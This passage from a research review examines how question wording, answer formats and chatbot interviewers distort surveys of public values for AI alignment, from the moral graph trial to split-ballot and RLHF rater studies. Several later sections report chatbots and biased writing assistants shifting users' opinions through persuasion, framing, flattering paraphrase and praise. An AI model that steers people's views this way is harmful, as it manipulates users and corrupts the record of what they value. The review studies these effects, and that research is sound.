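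The institute's 2023 report suggests that a superintelligent AI could extend the moral graph while humans check its reasoning, provided that the AI cannot produce moral reasoning that "sounds good" for arbitrary changes. The same condition applies to GPT-4, and reversed stories would test whether GPT-4 meets it.

### What the approval figures mean

After the trial, 89.1% of participants said they felt well represented. Klingefjord and colleagues asked them, among other things, whether the values they had submitted and voted for expressed what they care about, and counted answers of 4 or 5 on a five-point scale as agreement. The researchers take the result as evidence that the process is legitimate and that the cards capture people's values.

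Another explanation is that most people approve of pleasant, well-written text about themselves. Participants would find it hard to object to "Religious Adherence" unless they had a specific exception in mind, as the woman in the printed interview did. *Full-Stack Alignment* raises this problem for other methods that collect values as free text through long dialogues with an AI. It says that satisfied users may have been understood or subtly manipulated, "with no clear way to tell the difference". The paper presents the moral graph as an improvement because the card format excludes slogans, but the format does not show whether a value came from the participant or the chatbot.

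The other survey answers are just as ambiguous. In the 2023 report, 71% said the process had clarified their thinking. The interview may have helped them discover what they already valued, or it may have given them a value they then adopted. People who gave ideological first answers felt as well represented as everyone else. This suggests the process did not alienate them, but the result would be the same if everyone were just being polite. Interviewees also gave higher ratings than Polis voters, which is better evidence because Polis voters had as much reason to be polite. However, the interviewees' ratings may have been higher because a chatbot thanked them and restated their views, which did not happen for Polis voters.

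The Meaning Alignment Institute notes that participants rated only the process and had never used a model trained on their values. It expects satisfaction to fall once the graph has consequences that some people dislike.

Klingefjord and colleagues also report a figure of 89% for fairness, but they describe it in three different ways. According to the main text, participants saw their own value with two neighbours from the graph, one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise. Participants then said whether their value had ended up in a fair position, and 89% agreed. In an appendix, the researchers cite the same result as evidence that people endorsed the wiser value over their own in 89% of cases. In the abstract, they report that 89% thought the whole graph was fair.

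These are three different claims. A losing candidate can accept that an election was fair and still think that the winner is worse, and a participant who saw three cards did not judge a graph of 85. If participants answered the question in the main text, the 89% supports only the claim about fair positions. The layout may also have raised that figure, because everyone who saw both neighbours saw a value ranked below their own. The difference between the claims matters because Klingefjord and colleagues also use the endorsement claim to argue that people could check the moral reasoning of a more advanced AI. A direct test would show participants the two cards without saying which one others had preferred, and ask which should guide ChatGPT.

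Klingefjord and colleagues conclude that the values generalise beyond the scenarios they came from, because participants picked about 38% of the cards from their own scenario and about the same share from other scenarios. If a card such as "Igniting Curiosity" is useful for both homework and a political question, a developer needs fewer interviews.

But the software strongly influenced this result. It took the 12 most popular and 12 newest cards and showed each participant the six closest to their own value. Someone discussing abortion therefore saw a card from the homework scenario only if it resembled what they had said. The equal rates also conflict with the paper's claim that cards give detailed guidance for specific situations, because people should then pick cards from their own scenario more often. Cards general enough to suit any conversation would explain the equal rates just as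 well.

Participants passed over more than 60% of the cards, which is evidence against the idea that people approve of everything. But choosing from six cards encourages people to be more selective than a single yes-or-no question does. The institute could check how much the interviews contribute by mixing in decoys, cards that GPT-4 writes without interviewing anyone. If participants also picked the decoys 38% of the time, the result would show only that GPT-4 writes cards people like.

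## Experiments on question wording and answer format

The moral graph trial did not compare different wordings of its questions, but survey researchers have made such comparisons since the 1940s. In a split-ballot experiment, they randomly divide a sample in half and give each half a different version of one question. Because the split is random, any difference in answers too large to be sampling error must come from the wording.

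### "Forbid" and "not allow"

Donald Rugg's *Experiments in Wording Questions* (1941) compared two versions of a question about free speech. Interviewers asked one sample whether the United States should forbid public speeches against democracy, and a comparable sample whether it should allow them. Among people who gave an opinion, 54% would forbid the speeches and 75% would not allow them, although both answers amount to a ban. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated the experiment in the 1970s for *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981). By then far fewer Americans wanted a ban, but a large gap between the wordings remained.

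"Forbid" sounds harsher than "not allow", so people with mild objections may be unwilling either to forbid something or to allow it. On this explanation, their answers are consistent, because the two wordings divide "yes" from "no" at different points on one scale of opinion. *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) cites research showing that questions about opinions are more sensitive to wording changes than questions about facts.

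A developer can phrase most rules as either a prohibition or a permission. If responses followed the pattern in Rugg's experiment, the public would narrowly favour a ban when asked whether to forbid chatbots from giving their views on abortion, but would favour it by three to one when asked whether to allow them to do so.

### Agreeing with both sides

Schuman and Presser also tested agree/disagree questions. In one random group, 60% agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime. In another, 57% agreed with the reverse statement. If the two groups held the same opinions, at least 17% of people would have agreed with both statements. A third group had to choose between the two explanations, and only 46% blamed individuals.

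Acquiescence may come from politeness, or from deference to whoever wrote the statement. The psychologist Jon Krosnick also attributes it to satisficing, which means settling for the first acceptable answer instead of looking for the best one. Most people can quickly think of a reason to agree with a plausible statement, and a person who is satisficing stops there. Satisficing also explains why people choose an answer more often when it is at the top of a list. In Mercer's test of opt-in respondents, this effect shrank by more than half once the least careful people, identified by trap questions, were excluded.

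Social desirability, the wish to give an answer that makes a good impression, can affect even careful people. Someone who enjoys a flattering chatbot may still tell a researcher that chatbots should be blunt. A forced choice between flattery and bluntness would not help, because bluntness still sounds more respectable.

### Question order and page layout

In 1948, interviewers asked Americans whether the United States should admit communist reporters and let them send home the news as they saw it. When this question came first, 36% said yes. When it followed a question about whether Russia should admit American reporters, 73% said yes. Schuman and Presser repeated the experiment in 1980 and found a smaller effect, of about 20 points. The usual explanation is that the earlier question reminds people of fairness between countries. Neither answer is clearly the biased one, since a person who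 has just thought about fairness may have a better-considered view.

Order also affects people who label text for AI training. Kern and colleagues randomly assigned 917 Prolific participants to one of five page layouts for labelling the same 3,000 tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. Everyone read the same definitions.

| Layout | Offensive | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
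| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

The single screen took the fewest clicks and produced the fewest labels of both kinds, which fits satisficing. When participants went through all their tweets twice, each label was rarer in the second round, perhaps because the participants were tired. Of the models that Kern and colleagues trained on these labels, those trained on the one-screen labels were the worst at recognising offensive language, whichever layout the test data came from.

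What people see before a question can affect their answers. In an experiment reported in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), participants watched a video of a self-driving car behaving either safely or unsafely, then compared pairs of clips. Every clip in the comparisons showed legal driving, but participants' beliefs about the car's abilities changed which clips they preferred. Similarly, a person who has just read about a chatbot's medical errors may want it to refer a pregnant teenager to a doctor, while someone who trusts it may want it to answer her question itself.

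### Offering "no opinion"

Schuman and Presser asked people about the Agricultural Trade Act of 1978, a law that hardly anyone had heard of. About three in ten gave an opinion, but only about one in ten did when the question explicitly offered "don't know".

The political scientist Philip Converse used the term "non-attitudes" for answers with no real opinion behind them. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies his idea to AI. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. The paper summarises research suggesting that people produce non-attitudes to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Many questions about AI are unfamiliar to the public, so it matters that surveys include a "not sure" option.

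But a "no opinion" option also lets people avoid the effort of answering. *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality* (Krosnick et al., 2002) analysed nine experiments and found that offering the option did not make the remaining answers more consistent. Some people who chose it apparently had views they would have given with a little effort. A developer could offer "not sure", ask those who choose it which way they lean, and report the two sets of answers separately.

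### The disease problem

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. Programme A would save 200 people. Programme B had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Given this version, 72% chose A. Another group read that 400 people would die under A, and that B had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of them chose A, although the two versions describe the same outcomes. Tversky and Kahneman attributed the difference to people avoiding risk when they think about gains and accepting it when they think about losses.

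In *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), Richard Klein and colleagues gave the problem to more than 6,000 people in 36 samples and found the effect again, at about half its original size. David Mandel argued that people may read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200", in which case the two versions would describe different outcomes. In his experiment, the effect disappeared when the wording was "exactly 200". Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson then tested the more precise wording and still found the effect.

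The line between rewording a question and changing it is even less clear in moral dilemmas. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) surveyed 132 people about 20 situations in which breaking a moral rule would help someone. Each person saw one version of each situation. Spelling out the benefits of breaking the rule raised support for doing so by 8 points, vivid descriptions of suffering raised it by about 10, and replacing strangers with family or friends raised it by 12. Replacing strangers with family changes the facts, and many people believe they owe more to their families. The descriptions of suffering are closer to a pure wording effect, because people could already infer the suffering from the situation, such as the fear hostages feel.

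### Rating and ranking model answers

OpenAI had its participants rank chatbot replies. A developer can also have people score each reply separately, and the two formats often favor different replies. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected both kinds of judgment on 500 pairs of answers from a small language model. People rated each answer from 1 to 7 and ranked each pair by picking the better answer or calling a tie. The two formats gave different results for 59% of the pairs.

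Most of these disagreements involved a tie in only one format. The two formats produced different winners in 14% of pairs and the same winner in 27%, so when both produced a winner, the results differed about a third of the time.

Much of the mismatch between ratings and rankings may be ordinary disagreement between people. Bansal and colleagues also compared one person's ranking with the majority of three others, giving half a point when only one side called a tie, and found 63% agreement. Scoring the agreement between ratings and rankings the same way also gives 63%. The two figures are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that changing the format adds little to the disagreement already present between people.

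The evidence that format matters is better when people judge whole models. Bansal and colleagues trained one automatic scorer on ratings and another on rankings, both supplied by a language model. Each scorer then picked the best of 64 answers to every prompt, and people compared its picks with a reference model's answers. When these judges ranked answers, the ranking-trained scorer improved on the original model's win rate by 11.2 points and the rating-trained scorer by 5.3. When they gave ratings, the gains were nearly equal, at 4.3 and 5.0 points respectively.

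Bansal and colleagues think people attend to different qualities when rating answers than when ranking them, but their account is inconsistent. In their summary, they write that people rate dense answers higher, but in one of their examples, the rankers preferred the dense answer and the raters gave it a lower score.

### Asking the same moral question again

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, the kidney study, reports how often people changed their answers when asked the same questions in ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of its two experiments, 52 people chose between the same pairs of imaginary patients up to twenty times. The experiment randomized which side each patient appeared on to make the repeats harder to notice. People departed from their own most common answer at most 1% of the time on three easy pairs and 12% to 14% of the time on three hard pairs.

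For comparison, someone who answered twenty times by tossing a coin would differ from their own most common answer about 41% of the time. Most participants therefore had real leanings even on the hard pairs. Still, only 5 of the 52 never changed an answer.

On the hard pairs, answers that differed from a person's usual choice took 1.4 to 4.6 seconds longer on average, so haste does not explain the changes. People changed their answers most often when their other choices implied that the two patients were almost equally deserving. Someone who considers two patients equally deserving can pick a different one each time without changing their mind.

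The researchers also trained a statistical model on each session and compared the models' predictions. Models from different sessions of the same person agreed on 80% of all possible pairs, and models of different people agreed on 73%. The comparison probably understates how consistent people are, because each single-session model learned from only about 60 choices, while the comparison between people used all their sessions. Even for a simulated person who followed one fixed rule, models from different sessions agreed on only 89% of pairs.

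*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger version of the experiment, in which people changed their answers 6% to 20% of the time on average. The researchers analysed only the 404 of 1,410 participants who gave valid answers in at least three sessions, and people who drop out may well be less consistent. Some participants relied on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on, perhaps because they had worked out what mattered to them, or perhaps because they were tired. A developer would want to follow only the first kind of change, but could not tell the two apart from the choices alone.

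### Polls about pausing AI

In April 2023 the polling firm YouGov ran a split-ballot test on a six-month pause in some kinds of AI development. Support was 58% when the question was asked alone, 61% when it included supporters' views, and 60% when it included both sides' views. Even with 1,000 people in each group, chance could easily produce a three-point gap. The gap is also much smaller than Rugg's, though all three versions asked about the same action with the same verb.

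Results vary more between separate polls. In *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, a report for the think tank Rethink Priorities, Elsey and Moss (2023) estimated that 51% of Americans supported a pause, 25% opposed it and 20% were neutral. Among people who took a side, 67% were in favour, compared with 72% to 76% in the YouGov groups. The neutral option therefore explains some of the gap in the headline figures, but apparently not all of it.

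Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports 67% in favour, 16% against and 17% unsure in the summer of 2025. Verasight first told respondents that "some experts" had proposed a pause, then described it as limited to systems that can outperform humans at most tasks and lasting until stronger regulations were in place. Each of these phrases could raise support, and opinion may also have changed in two years. Without a second version of the question, nobody can tell how much the wording affected the result.

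The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) examined whether voters' preferences among competing approaches to overseeing advanced AI held when the questions were reworded. The institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June 2026, and the report concludes that most voters want measures for safe deployment rather than an outright ban or no restrictions.

### Random wavering and one-way shifts

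Like careless mistakes, random wavering averages out on a numerical scale but pulls a yes-or-no result towards 50%. If *q* is the share of people who usually say "yes", and everyone departs from their usual answer with probability *e*, then:

expected share of "yes" = q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e

This cannot overturn a majority if *e* is below one half and equal on both sides. A majority can disappear if its members waver more than those of the minority, or if the wording pushes people toward one answer. The figures in the table are invented.

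| What happens | People who usually say "yes" | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone departs from their usual answer 14% of the time | 60% | 57% |
| "Yes" people waver 20% of the time, "no" people 5% | 55% | 46% |
| A leading phrase turns one in ten "no" answers into "yes" | 48% | 53% |

Asking each person several times and counting their most common answer would correct the first two results, but not the effect of a leading phrase, which would bias answers in the same direction each time.

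Ghafouri and colleagues present evidence that inconsistency in AI data skews results in one direction. In a dataset where 100 people scored the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100, the less consistent half gave scores about 13 points lower than the other half. Removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

The scale could produce part of this pattern. A person who gives nearly every prompt a score above 90 has little room to be inconsistent, so strict raters look more reliable than lenient ones. A developer who filters out inconsistent raters might therefore remove people for their leniency. Comparing only raters with similar average scores would be fairer. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether such filtering produces better models.

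### Weak questions or no settled value?

Converse found that many Americans' answers to the same political questions changed almost at random over months or years, and concluded that many people had no opinion to measure. Christopher Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, argued instead that vague wording makes answers vary even when opinions are stable, and that correcting for this measurement error makes the opinions look much steadier.

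Ghafouri and colleagues divide inconsistent ratings of chatbot conversations into non-attitudes, preferences that people construct while answering, faults in the task, and real values that have not fully settled. One person scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions, and the researchers classify this as a non-attitude. They put 57% of 44 inconsistent ratings in that category, but the percentage does not describe ratings in general, because all 44 came from cases where the scores differed by at least 15 points. A random score for a greeting is also weak evidence about whether the person has settled views on abortion. On prompts that involved values, most of the inconsistencies looked like constructed preferences.

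Constructed preferences can still be informative. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that if a person chooses privacy over convenience in 75% of contexts, a developer can reasonably treat this as a weak preference for privacy. They object to treating it the same way as a random score or a choice that depends on the order of the options.

A split-ballot experiment shows each person only one wording, so it cannot determine whether a wording effect comes from unsettled views or from questions that only partly measure settled ones. Researchers would have to ask the same people both versions of the question, each more than once. Someone who consistently refuses both to forbid a chatbot from expressing opinions and to allow it has a stable view that each question measures only partly. Someone who gives different answers to the same question either has no settled view or finds the choice very close,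 and better wording will not produce a firm answer from that person.

### Remedies

To offset acquiescence, researchers can mix statements for and against a policy and reverse the scores of those against it. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) measured support for slowing AI development with two statements in favour and one against, each on a scale from 1 to 7. A person who strongly agreed with all three would score 7, 7 and, after reversal, 1, for an average of 5. This is above the neutral 4, so the scale removes only part of the bias. Two statements on each side would bring the average to 4. The same survey measured support for banning advanced AI with three statements that all began "I support", so that scale does nothing to offset acquiescence.

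Shuffling a list of answers stops any one of them from always benefiting from being first. Shuffling the order of the questions works less well. In the experiment on communist reporters, it would have given a figure of about 55%, which doesn't match the result for either order. Reporting the results for each order separately preserves the difference between them.

**Cognitive interviews.** In a cognitive interview, a researcher asks people how they understood a question and how they reached their answer. This can expose problems that repeating the question would miss. One person may always read "helpful" as "informative" and another as "comforting", and both will look consistent. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) reports similar interviews with 20 people about kidney allocation. Ten counted some facts about a patient only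 beyond a threshold, or otherwise unevenly. Six expressed uncertainty or a lack of confidence in their judgments, which simply choosing between two patients would have hidden.

A developer who tests several wordings in a split-ballot experiment can publish the whole range of results instead of a single figure. YouGov's range of 58% to 61% supports a claim that most respondents favoured a pause. Rugg's range of 54% to 75% would support a claim that most people favoured a ban, but not a claim about the size of that majority.

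**Time and information.** Asking people to confirm a choice does little to change it. In the larger kidney experiment, a window showed participants which patient they were about to choose and let them go back, but they did so in fewer than 2% of the repeated trials. Longer discussion has more effect, since 4 of the 20 people in the kidney interviews changed an opinion during them. The interviewer's questions may have influenced these changes, so the new opinions are not necessarily better. Asking some participants again later would show whether the changes last. If a developer re-asked 100 people and 14 gave a different answer, the estimated rate of change would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points.

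## Experiments on chatbots as interviewers

In a split-ballot experiment, everyone in the same half of the sample reads the same words, but a chatbot interviewer writes its follow-up questions during the interview. Suppose the chatbot asks whether an AI should give its own view on abortion, and a participant answers, "It depends." Asking "On how old the user is?" instead of "On what?" would suggest an answer to the participant.

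Chatbots also restate what people say and often write the final record. *Collecting Qualitative Data at Scale with Large Language Models* (2023) used a chatbot to interview 399 people about AI alignment. The chatbot had one module for follow-up questions and another for summarising the conversation as it went along. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026), a language model asks ten core questions and three to five follow-ups that quote the participant, then writes a summary of the person. In the moral graph trial, GPT-4 ended each interview by writing a text, which the participant approved.

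Human interviewers also choose follow-ups and summarise answers, so the effect of using a chatbot depends on whether it replaces a person or a written questionnaire.

### Chatbots and human interviewers

In *AI Conversational Interviewing*, Wuttke, Aßenmacher and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-4 with student interviewers in a university seminar on survey methods. They assigned roles at random and used the same questionnaire on politics and democracy in every interview. Two research assistants checked everything the interviewers said against a list of guidelines.

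| | GPT-4 | Student interviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 5 | 6 |
| Average duration | 22 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Breaches of the guidelines per interview | 72 | 64 |
| Average length of an answer | 52 words | 33 words |
| Coders' rating of how specific the answers were | 3.1 | 3.6 |
| Coders' rating of how engaged respondents were | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Respondents' rating of how interesting the interview was | 2.5 | 3.9 |

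GPT-4's interviews ran longer, so it broke the guidelines less often per minute than the students did (3.3 times against 4.0). The two also tended to break different rules. Students often failed to restate an answer to check that they had understood it, and they accounted for 75% of the cases in which an interviewer suggested an answer. GPT-4 accounted for 88% of the cases in which an interviewer did not follow up on a surprising or unclear answer, and 67% of those in which an interviewer judged an answer, usually by praising it.

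Praise can lead a participant as effectively as suggesting an answer. If the chatbot calls an answer about respecting a user's autonomy "quite insightful", the participant learns that such answers are welcome and may give more of them.

The longer answers to GPT-4 were, if anything, less specific. But most of the people GPT-4 interviewed typed at least some of their answers, while those the students interviewed spoke, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the interviewer from that of the medium. With eleven interviews in total, any of these differences could also be due to chance.

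*Conversations at Scale*, by the economists Friedrich Geiecke and Xavier Jaravel (2025), presents an open-source platform on which a language model can interview thousands of people. Geiecke and Jaravel asked sociology PhD students who specialise in qualitative methods to judge the transcripts. In a summary quoted in Digital Scholarship's *AI Can Carry out Qualitative Research at Unprecedented Scale*, they report that the AI interviews scored about as well as those of an average human expert under the same conditions. Judges can assess an interviewer's skill from a transcript, but they can't tell from it what the same respondent would have told somebody else.

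A literature review in *AI Conversational Interviewing* (Wuttke, Lang and colleagues, 2026), the sequel to the seminar study, is less favourable. It concludes that AI interviewers perform about as well as students but collect less rich data than experts. A developer who used a chatbot instead of 500 interviews by experts would therefore probably lose some depth, though few developers could pay for that many expert interviews.

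### Chatbots and fixed questions

In the largest of these trials, *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing*, Barari, Angbazo and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned about 1,800 members of an American opt-in panel to three versions of a survey about the country's most important problem, the economy, news sources and occupation. The first version was an ordinary web form with fixed questions. In the second, a chatbot categorized each open answer and asked the respondent to confirm the category. In the third, the chatbot asked one follow-up per question, almost always a request for more detail.

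Coders who did not know which version each respondent had seen found that answers to the two opinion questions more often contained specifics and reasons when respondents were asked follow-ups. But the extra text mostly used the same vocabulary as everyone else's answers, which suggests that the follow-ups drew out fuller versions of familiar views more than new ones. A developer who wants to collect unusual ideas might therefore gain less from follow-ups than they would expect from the longer transcripts.

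Follow-ups also doubled the average survey length from three minutes to six, and more people gave up. The fixed version lost 43 of the people who started it, about 7%, while the two chatbot versions lost 88 and 64, about 13% and 10%. Barari and colleagues are inconsistent about which chatbot version lost more. One passage attributes the 88 to the confirmation questions, and another attributes the extra drop-out to the follow-ups. Either loss could bias the results. The categories of answers occurred with similar frequency across the versions, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.88. This suggests that the same answers were common or rare in each version, but the frequency of any one category could still have shifted by several points.

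### Saying yes to a paraphrase

The second version of Barari and colleagues' survey tested whether people object when a chatbot misstates their answer, which matters a great deal for values cards. The table compares how often respondents confirmed the chatbot's category with how often human coders thought it was right in a sample of 100 answers per question.

| Question | Respondents who said "yes" | Coders who agreed |
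|---|---|---|
| Most important problem | 96% | 80% |
| Whether the economy is doing well | 96% | 91% |
| Reason for that opinion | 96% | 67% |
| Preferred news source | 93% | 61% |
| Occupation | 92% | 78% |

Barari and colleagues attribute the gap to acquiescence. It is possible to estimate how strong that tendency would have to be. Let *r* be the share of paraphrases that are right, *a* the share of people who say "yes" to a wrong one, and *y* the total share who say "yes". If everyone confirms a correct paraphrase, then:

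y = r + (1 − r)a, so a = (y − r)/(1 − r)

For the reasons people gave about the economy, this gives *a* = (0.96 − 0.67)/(1 − 0.67), or nearly 90%. Across the five questions, *a* ranges from just under 60% to nearly 90%. These figures are probably too high, because respondents know what they meant and coders must guess from a few words. Even if the coders were wrong in half of the disputed cases, many people would be approving descriptions that did not fit. The same tendency could inflate approval of a values card. A card offers more text to object to than a category such as "inflation", but it is also more flattering.

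### Speech, typing and a change of model

In the 2026 study, Wuttke and colleagues randomly assigned 1,039 Germans to a spoken AI interview about migration, a typed one, or a choice between the two. Only 571 (55%) were included in the analysis. About a quarter of the total were lost because respondents had to enter an identification number by hand and their interviews could not be matched to their survey answers. That problem is easy to fix, but drop-out among people told to speak is harder to address, since those with a noisy home or an old phone may also hold different opinions. Losing them could make an initially representative sample unrepresentative.

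Spoken interviews produced about twice as many words per person as typed ones (609 versus 300), and typed answers got shorter after about the tenth exchange. Most people still chose to type when they could. Respondents said the interview captured their views better than the standard survey, but many of them, especially those who had typed, would rather take the standard survey next time. Everyone took the interview first, so tiredness or novelty may have influenced these ratings.

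The interviews revealed differences that the closed questions missed. Supporters of two German parties, the Social Democrats and the liberal FDP, were fairly close on an 11-point scale of support for restricting immigration (5.2 and about 6.5). But social cohesion took up 19% of what the Social Democrats' supporters said and 9% of what the FDP's supporters said. Wuttke and colleagues call these contrasts exploratory. A developer would want this kind of finding, since two people who both oppose a chatbot's opinions on abortion may have reasons that call for different rules.

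Wuttke and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Chopra and Haaland in which AI interviews predicted people's behaviour six months later. However, *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* concludes that interviews elicit a person's traits but not the policies they use to make decisions. A participant might convincingly describe herself as compassionate without telling the developer whether she wants a chatbot to comfort a pregnant teenager or refer her to a doctor.

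The interviewer can also change between studies. When OpenAI released GPT-5 shortly before the German fieldwork, Wuttke and colleagues tried it with the instructions they had written for the older GPT-4o. It lost focus and asked so many follow-ups that the interviews became far too long, so they kept GPT-4o. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* had to switch models because the one used for its first group of participants was withdrawn before the second. If a developer repeats a public consultation a year later with a new model, some of the apparent change in public opinion may come from the interviewer.

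### Writing assistants with a built-in opinion

A chatbot that drafts a participant's statement resembles a writing assistant, and researchers have tested how an assistant that argues for one side affects its users. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society, some of them with an assistant configured to argue for one side. According to *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023), people who used this assistant were twice as likely as those who wrote without AI to produce a paragraph that agreed with it, and were more likely to express the same opinion in a survey afterwards.

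Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues then ran two experiments with 2,582 people in total, published in 2026 as *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*. The topics included the death penalty, standardised tests in education and voting rights for felons. Participants' attitudes again moved towards the position built into the autocomplete suggestions. The news site Particle.news reports in *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* that the shift was about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, even among people who did not accept the suggested text.

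*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that most participants did not notice the bias. Warnings made no difference to the shift in their attitudes. "We told people before, and after, to be careful", Naaman told Scientific American.

The suggestions also changed opinions more than ready-made arguments did. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports the researchers' explanation that people who write a biased view themselves come to hold it. If so, letting participants edit a chatbot's draft is not a complete safeguard, since they might adopt its opinion while editing. The draft's length may also matter. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) notes in its review of earlier work that longer suggestions appear to influence opinions more than short ones.

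### Chatbots told to persuade

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested how far a conversation with an AI can change people's opinions when it is meant to persuade them. In three of their four experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with an AI or a human, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, about as long as an interview in the moral graph trial.

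The AI moved attitudes by about 14 points compared with a chat unrelated to politics. This was 8.2 points more than randomly chosen Prolific workers achieved, 5.9 more than professional canvassers, and 4.6 more than debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. The AI raised donations by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for the canvassers.

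Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline does little to help a developer whose participants approve their statements as soon as the conversation ends, before the effect has had time to fade.

Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell participants whether their partner was an AI or ask them to guess. Participants were poor at detecting false claims. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the partner had lied or made things up. The experiments did not test warnings, though the researchers cite other work in which labelling a message as AI-written did not make it less persuasive.

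The AI's advantage over humans seems to come from how much information it supplies. It wrote 294 words per message and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to a human debater's message length and speed, it made about 12 claims and lost its lead over the best-prepared debaters. It still moved attitudes by nearly 10 points, so short messages alone do not make a chatbot harmless.

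### Influence without an instruction to persuade

These results show what a chatbot can do when told to change minds. An interviewer is told not to, and if it only asks short questions, it makes few of the factual claims that predicted persuasion. A neutral interview may still shift answers, but these results don't show that it would shift them by 14 points.

A chatbot can shift people's choices by changing only how it frames the facts. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had people discuss US defence spending with one of three chatbots. All three gave the same facts, but one appealed to values that favour lower spending, one appealed to values that favour higher spending, and one was neutral. On average, people's budget choices moved in the direction of the framing. But a third of the conservatives who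 talked to the chatbot favouring lower spending kept or hardened their original view, as did over half of the liberals who talked to the one favouring higher spending. The analysis covers only 336 of 514 recruits because the others dropped out or did not meet the study's conditions, and those who remained may have been easier or harder to influence than the rest.

The researchers did not draw attention to the framing, so the experiment does not show whether a warning would have helped. Wise and colleagues summarise related work by Fisher and colleagues, who gave openly partisan chatbots to 299 Republicans and Democrats (the number comes from GeekWire's *AI chatbots sway political opinions but education could offer protection*). Recognising the bias gave people little protection, and knowing more about AI gave them slightly more.

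A model can frame a topic without anyone choosing the frame. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) describes a study in which popular chatbots' summaries of historical events, written in answer to simple questions, influenced readers' social and political opinions. Dolan (2026), in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, calls the shifts subtle and adds that the information was accurate. But the participants were reading accounts of events, which give a model more room to select and emphasise than an interview question does.

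The closest evidence on neutral conversation comes from the experiment by Rahman, Sadek and Desai, in which a chatbot that recommended nothing still briefly shifted people towards personal interests. Together these studies make it likely that neutral interviews have some effect, though probably a smaller and less lasting one than deliberate persuasion. A developer could measure this effect by randomly assigning half of the participants to an interview and half to a printed version of its core questions, then asking everyone the same closed questions about what a chatbot should do.

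### The case for chatbots

The main attraction of chatbot interviewers is their lower cost. Geiecke and Jaravel point out in *Our Open-Source Tool Allows AI-Assisted Qualitative Research at Scale* (Social Science Space, 2024) that traditional interviews take so much time and money that they reach few people. A London School of Economics poster on their project (2025) shows what an open interview can add. When a chatbot asked people what gives their lives meaning, they mentioned pets as often as religion. A researcher listing answers in advance would surely include religion but might well forget pets.

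People may also be more candid with a machine. Participants in *Chatbots for Data Collection in Surveys* (2025) were comfortable sharing information with both humans and chatbots, but favoured chatbots for personal thoughts because chatbots do not judge. Stated preferences are weaker evidence than a comparison of what participants disclosed. They are still a serious reason to use chatbots for the abortion scenario, since some people who have had an abortion would not discuss it with a stranger. A chatbot that praises some answers loses some of this advantage, because praise is also a judgment.

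One model can interview people in many languages, which would otherwise require many trained interviewers. However, it may ask questions and summarise answers in a similar style everywhere. *When Stereotypes GTG* describes research in which Indian authors using an AI assistant wrote about Indian festivals and food in more generic or exotic terms. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) states the problem in its title. If a model writes everyone's final statement, people in different countries may seem to agree more than they do.

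These advantages matter more when a developer is collecting ideas than when it wants to report percentages, because a small push in the same direction in every conversation would bias the percentages.

### Remedies

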